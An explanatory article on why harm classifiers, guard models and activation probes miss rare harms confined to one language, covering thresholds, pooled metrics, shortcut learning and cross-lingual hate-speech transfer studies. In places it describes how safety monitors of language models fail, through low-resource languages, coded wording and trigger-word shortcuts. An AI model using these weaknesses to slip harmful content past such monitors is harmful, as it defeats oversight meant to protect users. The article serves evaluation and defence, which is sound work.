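# How well harm classifiers detect rare harms confined to one language or context

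## Harm classifiers and harms that appear in one domain

A harm classifier, also called a safety detector, is a program that labels a text, conversation or action as harmful or harmless. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts. Companies that offer large language models run them on users' prompts, the model's answers and the steps that AI agents take. Most harm classifiers learn from labelled examples, which come mainly from a few languages, platforms and uses.

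Some harms are confined to one domain, meaning that nearly all their cases occur in a single source of data, such as one language or setting. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets from a single day, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Caste-based hate was unique to India and rare even there. A classifier can miss most cases of such a harm and still have an excellent overall score.

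### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest kind of harm classifier is a text classifier fine-tuned to detect hate speech or toxicity. Developers take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on posts that annotators have labelled. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned the open-weight model LLaMA-3-8B separately for each of 14 languages, using about 2,000 to 9,000 posts per language, roughly half of them hateful. The classifier estimates the probability that a post is harmful and flags the post if that probability reaches a threshold the operator has set.

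An operator can also use two thresholds. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier for Bangla prompts. A prompt is refused if its probability of being "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Below that threshold, it goes to review if the classifier is unsure, meaning its most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and otherwise goes through. The developers keep a second setting, with the refusal threshold at 0.35, for operators who would rather catch more harm and accept more false alarms.

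A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to classify another model's inputs, outputs or actions. *Llama Guard* (2023) is an early example, and its main novelty was putting the list of forbidden categories in the prompt, where an operator can change it. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reprints the default prompt for Llama Guard's successor. The prompt contains a task description, eleven categories from violent crimes to sexual content, and the conversation. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second.

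A one-word verdict doesn't look like a score, but there is one underneath. Before a language model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token it could write. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) takes the logits u for "unsafe" and s for "safe" and turns them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

The guard model then flags the content when p reaches the threshold. This only works if the verdict is the first thing the model writes. Some guard models offer coarser settings. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model with three verdicts (safe, controversial and unsafe). The operator chooses whether "controversial" counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

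An activation probe is a much smaller classifier. While a language model processes a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token at each layer. A probe takes only these numbers as input, not the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, averages the results over all tokens, adds a constant and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above the threshold, the system can stop the model from continuing. Probes add little computation because the monitored model has to compute the activations anyway.

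Guard models and probes overlap. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that uses the model's hidden states to score every token, with a separate threshold for each category of harm. The guard can pass flagged content to a slower reasoning model for a second check.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both but cannot lower either, so neither figure means much alone. For example, a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, also depends on how common the harm is in the data.

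AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, a classifier with a high AUC can still be used with a bad one.

Developers choose thresholds in different ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two. One maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The other equals the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

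All three procedures depend on the available examples. The guarantee of missing nothing covers only harmful cases that someone has already collected, and a harm with no cases in the validation data doesn't affect the threshold. Having few or no examples of a harm can therefore weaken detection both when the classifier is trained and when the developer sets the threshold.

### Four ways in which domains differ

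A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a language, a platform or a deployment context. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying changes between training and use, treats each domain as a fixed distribution over inputs and labels. The training and test data are then mixtures of domains in different proportions. Data are out-of-distribution when they come from a distribution that the training data did not cover.

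The inputs may look different while the rule for labelling them stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. A request for bomb-making instructions is as harmful in Burmese as in English, though the two languages share hardly any words. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) relied on this principle to build part of their test set, *SEA-SafeguardBench*. They took 600 items from English safety datasets and had human translators and annotators produce versions in seven Southeast Asian languages.

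The harm may also be more or less common in the new domain, which is called prior shift. Tonneau and colleagues found that 1.7% of Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.2% of Kenyan ones. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% in both countries. About 58% of the tweets it flags in India would be hateful, compared with about 14% in Kenya. Pure prior shift is the easiest difference to correct. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that someone who knows the new proportions can adjust the classifier's probabilities with Bayes' theorem.

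In concept shift, the same content gets a different label. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) collected labels for 1,580 English posts from annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five annotators in each country labeled each post, and the majority label counted as that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labeled one post with a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hateful, but those in Singapore and the United States did not.

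Some of that disagreement is surely noise, because a panel of five is small. To check whether noise explained all of it, Lee and colleagues regrouped the annotators at random 100,000 times. On average, pairs of countries agreed markedly less than pairs of random groups, so nationality accounts for part of the disagreement.

Written policies produce concept shift too. The Qwen Team's largest guard model reached an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a set of labelled English prompts. On a set from OpenAI, it scored higher in loose mode (81.3) than in strict mode (68.8), probably because the two sets were labelled using different definitions of harm. If so, no single setting can suit both. People within one country sometimes disagree about what is harmful. Tasawong and colleagues had to add a "sensitive" label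 for cases such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, which is legal but which some Thais consider inappropriate.

Finally, the features that mark the harm may never occur in the training data. For example, a training set of American posts may contain no caste slurs. This need not involve concept shift, since annotators everywhere might agree on the label once someone explained the word. It is worse than ordinary covariate shift, because a translated bomb request has counterparts in the training data and a caste slur may have none. Correcting the proportions doesn't help either, because the classifier has no examples that connect the slur with harm.

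Harms confined to one domain tend to combine these differences. Caste abuse is more common in India than elsewhere, much of its vocabulary is local, and annotators from other countries may not recognise it.

### Absent from training, or present but rare

The literature often conflates domain generalisation with subpopulation shift. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) define domain generalisation as learning from one or more domains to make as few errors as possible on a domain that the developer cannot access during training. If the developer has any data from the target domain, even unlabelled, the task is domain adaptation, which is easier. In subpopulation shift, every test domain is present in training but the proportions change. A typical case is the toxicity benchmark CivilComments-WILDS, whose domains are demographic groups.

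The usual goals also differ. Koh and colleagues typically measure average error on the unseen domains for domain generalisation, and error on the worst-performing domain for subpopulation shift. They concede that real problems don't always fit one description, since a domain can appear in the training set at a very low frequency.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses "subpopulation shift" to mean a change in the proportions of subgroups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, start from the same definition but list four basic types of shift, including "attribute generalization", in which some subgroups have no training data. This fits the definition, since a proportion can be zero, but in practice having no examples is very different from having a few. With 20 examples of a harm, a developer can give them extra weight in training or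 set some aside for a rough measure of recall, but with none, the developer can do neither.

Qwen3Guard can face either subpopulation shift or domain generalisation, depending on the user's language. The Qwen Team states that it supports 119 languages and dialects. Of the roughly 1.19 million training samples, 26.6% are in Chinese, 21.9% in English and 2.5% in Thai, so a Thai user faces subpopulation shift. The team gives separate figures for thirteen languages, and all the others together make up 5.64%, or about 67,000 samples. The team machine-translated its material into only 15 additional languages, which suggests that many of the remaining hundred or so have no safety examples. Users of those languages face domain generalisation, and the guard presumably relies on what the underlying model learned in its general training.

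Even the Thai figure may overstate coverage. Translated samples reflect the harms of their source language, so a dataset can contain plenty of Thai text and still lack harms specific to Thailand. The relevant measure is the number of training examples of a given harm in a given domain, which a table of languages doesn't show.

### How a pooled score hides a missed harm

Yang and colleagues note that a model can perform well overall and poorly on rare subgroups. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 harmful cases, 200 involve some behaviour X, with 20 in language A and 180 in language B. If a classifier has 30% recall on the 180 cases of X in language B and 95% on everything else, its overall recall is still about 94%.

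| Harmful cases | Number | Recall | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All other behaviours | 9,800 | 95% | 9,310 |
| Behaviour X in language A | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Behaviour X in language B | 180 | 30% | 54 |
| Total | 10,000 | 93.8% | 9,383 |

Pooled recall is 93.8%, but recall on behaviour X is 36.5% (73 out of 200). If the classifier missed all of the 180 cases, pooled recall would still be 93.3%.

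Breaking the results down by language does little to reveal the failure. Suppose half of the 9,800 other cases are in language B. Recall is then 95% in language A and 92.7% in language B, a gap that few developers would find alarming. Testing behaviour X only in language A is misleading, because recall there is 95%. The failure becomes obvious only when someone measures recall on behaviour X in language B or across both languages.

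Poor performance on the 180 cases is just as hard to see in the AUC. If the classifier has an AUC of 0.98 on the other 9,820 cases and ranks the 180 no better than chance, the pooled AUC is 0.97.

The pooled figure also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. Raising recall on the 180 cases from 30% to 95% would catch 117 more of them, but this would improve the pooled score only about as much as raising recall on everything else from 95% to 96.2%, which would catch about 118 more cases.

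## What a classifier learns when a harm occurs in only one language

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the classifier to minimise its average error across all the labelled examples. ERM uses any feature that predicts the label, including one that just happens to accompany the harm in the training data. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut if its link to the harm is unstable. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, traces many shortcuts to biased datasets. Such datasets can lead a classifier to rely on a photograph's background instead of the object in it. If a harm occurs in only one language, the language itself can become a shortcut.

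### All the harmful examples are in one language

Suppose a developer has 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts in Swahili and 50,000 harmless texts in English. These numbers are invented, but most hate-speech datasets are in English, and the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) lists Swahili among the languages on which models do poorly.

Now take a rule that flags every Swahili text and no English text. It makes 500 mistakes in 51,000 texts, so its accuracy is 99.0%. Its recall is 100%, because all the harmful texts are in Swahili. For the AUC, the rule ranks a harmful text correctly against any harmless English text and ties with any harmless Swahili one, which counts as half:

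AUC = 50,000/50,500 + ½ × 500/50,500 = 0.995

Yet the rule contains no information about the harm. A program that looked for common Swahili words like "na" (and) could apply it.

Training would favour the language rule over a rule that flags nothing, even though both have an accuracy of 99.0%. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, in which the loss on each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A classifier that gives every text the same probability of harm, 500/51,000, has a total loss of about 2,810. One that gives English texts a probability of 0 and Swahili texts a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. Using language alone therefore reduces the loss by 75%. The language rule is also easy to learn, since nearly every word of a Swahili text identifies the language, while a particular threat may appear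 in only a few of the 500 harmful texts.

To reduce the remaining 693, the classifier has to separate harmful from harmless Swahili. It can learn to do this from the 500 harmless Swahili texts, because the shortcut of flagging all Swahili fails on them. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls examples on which a shortcut fails "bias-conflicting". Here they make up only 1% of the data, but a large model might well learn the distinction. If it doesn't, it will flag harmless Swahili texts, and a larger share of its flags will be wrong in use than in training because the harm is rarer in use. If 1% of 10,000 Swahili posts are harmful, flagging all 10,000 produces 9,900 false flags.

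The classifier may also miss the same harm in English, even if it learns to recognise it in Swahili. "Flag this harm in any language" and "flag this harm if the text is in Swahili" fit the training data equally well, because the data contains no English examples of the harm. Training may even favour the Swahili-only rule. Some of the 50,000 English texts probably resemble the harm, such as news reports that quote it, and the Swahili-only rule correctly leaves all of them unflagged.

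The table shows how the flag-all-Swahili rule would do on three test sets.

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both languages, in the same proportions as in training | 100% | 1.0% | 0.995 |
| Swahili texts only | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| English texts only, with cases of the harm added | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

A developer who sets aside a random part of the original data for testing will get the figures in the top row.

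Jung and van der Plas (2024), in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, showed that real models learn from language in this way, though they studied product reviews rather than harm. They trained a multilingual language model to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews in six languages. Every language and every rating was equally common in the training data overall, but a third of the German, English and Chinese reviews had one star, compared with 6.6% of the French, Spanish and Japanese ones. In the test data, 20% of the reviews in each language had one star, but the model predicted one star for 27.3% of the German, English and Chinese reviews and 13.9% of the others. Its accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on the same number of reviews without the skew.

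The skew also changed the model's activations. In a second experiment, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, in English or French. A simple classifier identified the language from the activations 61.5% of the time after balanced training and 92.8% of the time after skewed training. In both experiments, skewed training made words that were uninformative in balanced training count as evidence for the label more common in their language. The link between language and label was much weaker than in the Swahili example, where English texts are never harmful, so a classifier in that example should be more likely to rely on language.

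Commercial classifiers can also score the same text differently depending on its language. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) tested Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. In a sample of 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the median tweet scored 0.085 higher in German than in English machine translation. With a removal threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Italian tweets scored about the same as their translations.

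This is the same symptom as in the Swahili example, but the cause may differ. The model is proprietary, so Nogara and colleagues could not inspect it. A few exact scores made up more than 10% of the German results, which may point to a technical fault rather than a shortcut.

### The harm is absent from the training data

If the harm first appears after deployment, the classifier will have been trained without examples of it. Detection depends on whether the underlying model represents the new harm similarly to harms the developer labeled, and on whether the classifier uses the features they share.

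A harm classifier trained on a multilingual model's activations can work across languages because some layers represent a sentence and its translation similarly. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) finds such layers by checking that the activations for English sentences and their translations are more alike than those for random pairs of sentences, then trains a harm classifier on the chosen layer. A Swahili translation of a harmful English training example should therefore get a similar score.

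Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested harm detection in 23 languages. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful prompts in ten languages with plenty of text online, then scored new prompts along it. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in the ten source languages, so a threshold that worked for the source languages could miss them. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the new language often helped.

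Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that such results depend on easy test data. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In one experiment, where the harmless prompts came from an unrelated dataset, the AUC was 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. In the other, where the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones, the AUC was 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, but still 0.993 in French. A second model gave similar results. Poor translation probably doesn't fully explain the lower AUCs, since the Telugu and Vietnamese translations had similar measured quality, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese.

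Balani and Panda call the 200 harmful prompts in their data "safe requests". This looks like a slip, since their test set, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. Recalibrating the threshold can correct scores that are uniformly too low, but it can't help much when the classifier ranks harmful and harmless prompts almost at random, as it does in Amharic if their result is right.

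Both studies translated existing prompts, so their test sets, like translated training data, may lack harms specific to the new language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) cautions that machine translation may lose culturally specific nuances, and that its checks cannot guarantee that a prompt is equally harmful to speakers of the target language. A harm that exists only in Swahili is a harder case, and a classifier might miss it for several reasons.

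A slur may have no equivalent in the languages with labelled data. The error analysis in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) mentions "vale pico", a toxic expression for "worthless" reportedly used in South America, whereas words like "idiot" are common across Indo-European languages. A local slur may still have appeared in a model's general training data, often next to other abuse, so the model may represent it as abusive. This is less likely for a rare word in a language with little text. Classifiers can also make the opposite error and mistake a language's everyday taboo interjections for hatred of women, which *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) gives as a possible reason for failed transfer.

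Coded and indirect language lacks the surface features of open abuse. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) give the example of a man who writes that he is tired of doing everything himself and needs a woman to do the chores. They say many detectors perform poorly on such posts because slurs and open hostility dominate the training data. Replacing an open insult with a code can even make a hateful message look safer to a classifier. Nogara and colleagues cite work on German Telegram messages where well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered Perspective's toxicity scores.

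Some harmful messages can't be understood without knowing local history. Suppose someone tells a member of a minority to "remember" a certain village where a massacre took place. Only people who know about the massacre would recognise the threat. A model that has read about it might recognise the threat too, but translating the sentence would not help a model that hasn't.

Finally, the training data may contain no labelled examples of this kind of behaviour in any language. If the harmful examples are all threats and insults, a polite message from a fraudster has little in common with them. The underlying model may represent fraud well, but the classifier has not been trained to connect it with the label "harmful".

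### Trigger words and phrasing

Shortcuts can also arise within a single language. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using mostly English datasets and seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two classes, trained on the model's activations at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

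Wang and colleagues tested how the probes handled new sources by training them on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and malicious prompts from one of two other datasets. The probes flagged between 0% and 43.4% of the prompts in two unseen malicious sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of those in an unseen harmless set. Larger models did no better, and one probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 0.4% of AdvBench.

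They then ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on test data from the same sources, and usually more than 95%. A classifier can therefore score well on those datasets without understanding harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

The next control is more direct. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the results. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts without changing their meaning, most of the false alarms disappeared. These are the figures for AdvBench, from probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data:

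| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after rephrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Individual words also triggered false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in the safe half of XSTest, which contains questions like "How to kill a Python process". Using activations from an earlier layer did not fix the failures on unseen datasets, and replacing the support vector machine with a small neural network did not stop the false alarms on harmless rewrites.

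Yet when the researchers asked three of the models to classify the prompts, the models got at least 96.5% of the malicious ones and 99.8% of the harmless ones right. The probes had learned something other than this distinction, even though the models could make it.

The controls are strong evidence that phrasing and trigger words cause false alarms, but they are less conclusive about the missed attacks. All the results are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so some missed attacks may have scored higher than harmless prompts but just below the threshold, as in the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues studied. Shortcuts also may not explain every such failure. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which dataset-specific features did not account for a similar drop.

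### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose the developer in the Swahili example collects ten times as much data from the same sources, giving 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless Swahili texts and 500,000 harmless English ones. The flag-all-Swahili rule has the same accuracy, recall and AUC as before, and predicting from language alone still removes 75% of the loss. The extra Swahili texts may help the classifier separate harmful from harmless texts in that language. But none of the English texts are harmful, so the larger dataset does no more than the original to teach the classifier to flag the harm in English.

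Adding only harmless English texts makes the shortcut look better. With 500,000 of them and the original 1,000 Swahili texts, the shortcut's accuracy rises to 99.9% and its AUC to 0.9995.

Shortcuts can also come from how researchers collect data. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* discusses a set of English tweets about immigrants on which a classifier scored only 36.8 macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes), even though its training data came from the same collection. Earlier researchers attributed the low score to the words and hashtags used to find the tweets and to a large difference between the training and test sets. Searching for more tweets with the same words would preserve the connection between those words and the label.

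The developer needs examples that contradict the shortcut. If the original data also included 500 harmful English texts, the flag-all-Swahili rule would have a recall of 50% and an AUC of 0.745. Language would still predict the label to some extent, since half of the Swahili texts but only 1% of the English ones would be harmful. Jung and van der Plas correct such imbalances by giving each example a weight:

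weight = texts in the language / (number of classes × texts in the language with that label)

Each harmful English text would get a weight of 50.5 and each harmless one a weight of 0.505. Harmful and harmless texts would then carry equal total weight within each language, so language alone would not predict harm. In the experiment with Amazon reviews, this weighting recovered about half of the lost accuracy. It could not work in the original Swahili example, because there are no harmful English texts to weight.

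English examples of other harms would be enough to stop the classifier from treating all English text as safe. To teach it to detect this harm in English, the developer needs English examples of it, and the obvious way to get them is to translate the Swahili ones. But if the developer translates only the harmful texts, the classifier may learn to treat machine translation as a sign of harm, so the developer needs to translate the harmless Swahili texts too.

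The harmless examples should also resemble the harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, one harmful and one legitimate. Probes trained on broad collections of harmful and harmless prompts flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the main set of 70 pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Training on labelled pairs enabled probes to tell the two apart in all three models on which the researchers tried this.

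## Hate-speech classifiers across languages

Researchers usually check whether a hate-speech classifier carries over to another language by training it on one language and testing it on the other. Bokaei and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 14 languages and tested each one on all 14 test sets, which makes 196 combinations. They repeated the training with five random seeds. Most of the posts came from Twitter between 2016 and 2023. The team counted posts as harmless if the original annotators had called them offensive or abusive but not hateful.

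### Fourteen classifiers on fourteen test sets

The scores are macro-F1 out of 100. On a test set that is half hateful, as most of these are, flipping a coin would score about 50 and giving every post the same label would score 33.

When the training and test posts were in the same language, macro-F1 scores ranged from 75 in Korean and Chinese to 96 in English. The range was much wider when the languages differed. The English classifier scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. The Chinese classifier scored 42 on Spanish and 38 on Arabic, which is worse than random guessing. It probably gave most Arabic posts the same label. Bokaei and colleagues report neither recall nor AUC, so it isn't clear whether the classifier missed hate speech or flagged harmless posts, or whether a new threshold would have helped.

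Fine-tuning a model on one language can make it worse at detecting hate speech in another than not fine-tuning it. Bokaei and colleagues also prompted LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, without giving it any labelled posts. It scored 72 on Arabic, 79 on Spanish and 74 on German. In Spanish and German, prompting worked better than fine-tuning on 9,000 English posts, though the comparison is not exact because the two versions of the model differ.

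Some other language pairs worked very well. The Urdu classifier scored 85 on Hindi and 79 on Bengali, the same as the classifiers trained on those languages, while the prompted model scored only 70 and 58. The Arabic classifier scored 80 on Persian, matching the Persian classifier. According to the paper, some of these classifiers beat the ones trained on the target language, but most of its figures show a tie.

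Bokaei and colleagues then read posts that the classifiers got right or wrong. Classifiers could detect explicit hate even in distant languages. For example, the Persian classifier recognised a French post telling a "filthy race" to die. The Spanish classifier caught crude insults against Chinese feminists but struggled with a post that belittled women by referring to a Tang dynasty emperor whose reputation was ruined by his consort's family. The Korean classifier did better on such posts. The Urdu classifier often missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali classifier caught. These examples are hand-picked, and only some of the datasets label implicit hate, so nobody can yet say how large the difference between explicit and implicit hate is. But the examples fit the worry that detection transfers least well for harms confined to one language.

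### Why pooling all the languages hurts some of them

An operator with data in 14 languages might prefer to train one classifier on all of it. Bokaei and colleagues tried this with two pools of data. One contained all the training posts, about 97,000, and the other contained 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts from each language. They also trained classifiers on smaller clusters of languages, shown in the last column.

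| Language | Training posts | Own language only | All posts pooled | Equal shares pooled | Cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 9,000 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| French | 7,483 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Turkish | 9,010 | 90 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Spanish | 9,000 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| German | 9,008 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Urdu | 9,000 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
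| Hindi | 4,171 | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Indonesian | 9,005 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| Persian | 2,060 | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Malay | 3,403 | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Korean | 3,065 | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Chinese | 4,950 | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |

Pooling all the data raised the Spanish score by 5 points but lowered the Persian and Malay scores by 16 points each. Two smaller models from Google's Gemma family showed the same pattern, losing 9 to 14 points in Persian, Hindi, Bengali and Malay.

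The dominance of high-resource languages can't fully explain the losses. Bokaei and colleagues attribute them to this dominance, which they say weakens the signals a classifier needs for other languages, but Bengali had as many training posts as English and still lost 13 points. Persian is the clearest test, because the pool with equal shares kept nearly all the Persian data and raised its share from 2% to 7%. Persian regained only 3 of the 16 points it had lost, and Malay regained 1. But Hindi regained 8 of its 12 lost points, so its small share in the first pool may have been its main problem.

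Conflicting labels are another likely cause. The Malay dataset defines hate as an attack on the dignity of a group, yet one post labelled hateful complains that cars squeeze motorcyclists off the road. A Hindi post labelled as hate says bitterly that the country still has more temples and mosques to build. English annotators would probably have called both harmless. A pooled classifier could learn a separate rule for each language, since it can tell the languages apart, but it would have to learn the Malay rule from 3,403 posts while more than 90,000 others train it on different rules.

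Pooling languages doesn't always lower scores. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on sixteen datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. Compared with training on one language, pooling raised the overall score from 71.9 to 74.4 in German and from 75.0 to 76.9 in Spanish, and left English at 86.6. These three languages also gained or held steady in the 14-language study, so the two results are compatible. Neither result gives much reason to expect that pooling would help a classifier for Malay.

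### Clusters, and what predicts transfer

Bokaei and colleagues looked for groups of languages whose classifiers did well on one another's test sets. They found five:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

Turkish belonged to no cluster. Training one classifier per cluster did at least as well as training on a single language in every case. The paper's text reports an average gain of 5.62 points, but the scores in its table give an average of 2.9, and the Gemma models gained 2.4 and 2.1. Some of these gains represent only a few posts. The Persian test set has 230 posts, so a 3-point gain is about seven posts. The 16-point loss from pooling is about 37 posts, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

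The researchers caution that they chose the clusters using the same matrix of scores that the cluster training was then meant to confirm. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone could pick good partners for a fifteenth language. To check whether a single language was responsible for the gains, they removed one language at a time from the three largest clusters, trained on the rest and tested on the missing language.

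The results of this check are oddly good. With no Arabic in the training data, the first cluster's classifier scored 93 on Arabic, the same as with Arabic included and higher than the classifier trained on Arabic alone. Scores on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian also stayed the same when the language being tested was left out of training. Yet the Persian classifier on its own scored only 63 on Arabic, and Gemma models trained on Persian, Urdu or Indonesian alone scored between 49 and 71. The paper doesn't explain why training on the three languages together works so much better than training on each alone. Until someone reproduces these figures, they are weak evidence that data from the rest of a cluster can replace data in the target language.

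To find out what predicts good transfer, Bokaei and colleagues compared the 182 cross-language scores with three properties of each pair. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| Property of the pair | Correlation with the transfer score |
| --- | --- |
| Similarity of the two languages' grammar and ancestry | 0.46 |
| Overlap between the years when the posts were collected | 0.35 |
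| Difference in the number of hateful training posts | −0.19 |

Linguistic similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank (0.46² = 0.21). It doesn't explain why Indonesian transfers so well to Persian (79), an unrelated language. Bokaei and colleagues suggest, from reading examples, that shared religious and political themes help in such cases, but they did not measure this.

The three properties also can't explain why scores differ by direction, because each has the same value both ways. Arabic to Persian scored 80, but Persian to Arabic scored 63. Indonesian to Malay scored 78, and the reverse 63. The amount of data in the source language could explain these gaps, since the Arabic and Indonesian sets each have about 4,500 hateful training posts, while the Malay set has 1,701 and the Persian set 1,002. The analysis uses only the absolute difference in size, which doesn't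 show which set is larger.

Each language has only one dataset or collection behind it, so comparing languages also means comparing different annotators, topics and definitions. The English and French data, for instance, use the same definition of hate, word for word, which may have helped the English classifier on French as much as the shared vocabulary did.

### Classifiers trained only on English

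Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, warned early on against relying on English data. She tested classifiers on hate against immigrants and women in English, Italian and Spanish, including languages for which they had no labelled training posts. She examined which words drove the classifiers' decisions and found that they misclassified harmless taboo interjections as hate. One example is an Italian post about breaking a washing machine that ends in "porca puttana". The phrase contains a vulgar word for a prostitute, but Italians use it to vent frustration, much as English speakers use "damn it". A classifier that learned to associate such words with misogyny from English posts has no training examples of this Italian usage.

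More recent results point to the opposite error, which is missing hateful posts. When Dang and colleagues trained BERT on English alone, it got a macro-F1 of 45.2 on a Vietnamese test set in which 18% of the posts are hateful. A classifier that flags nothing would get 45.1, the average of an F1 of 90.1 on the harmless class and 0 on the hateful one. The same calculation for the three Spanish test sets gives 42.9, 36.3 and 48.5, and the English-trained classifier scored 43.0, 36.2 and 48.5. It almost certainly missed nearly all the hate in both languages, although a macro-F1 in the forties could be mistaken for the score of a mediocre classifier.

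Adding German and Vietnamese training data raised the overall Spanish score only from 44.0 to 45.2, compared with 75.0 for a classifier trained on Spanish. In the 14-language study, by contrast, the score was still 94 when Spanish was left out of its cluster. LLaMA-3-8B is a far stronger model than BERT, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

A larger model does not remove the problem either. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 650,000 examples from 36 English hate-speech datasets. They tested it in other languages with HateCheck, a set of short test cases that each contain one type of hate speech or one type of harmless text that a classifier might mistake for it. They kept the instructions in English and changed only the language of the text to classify.

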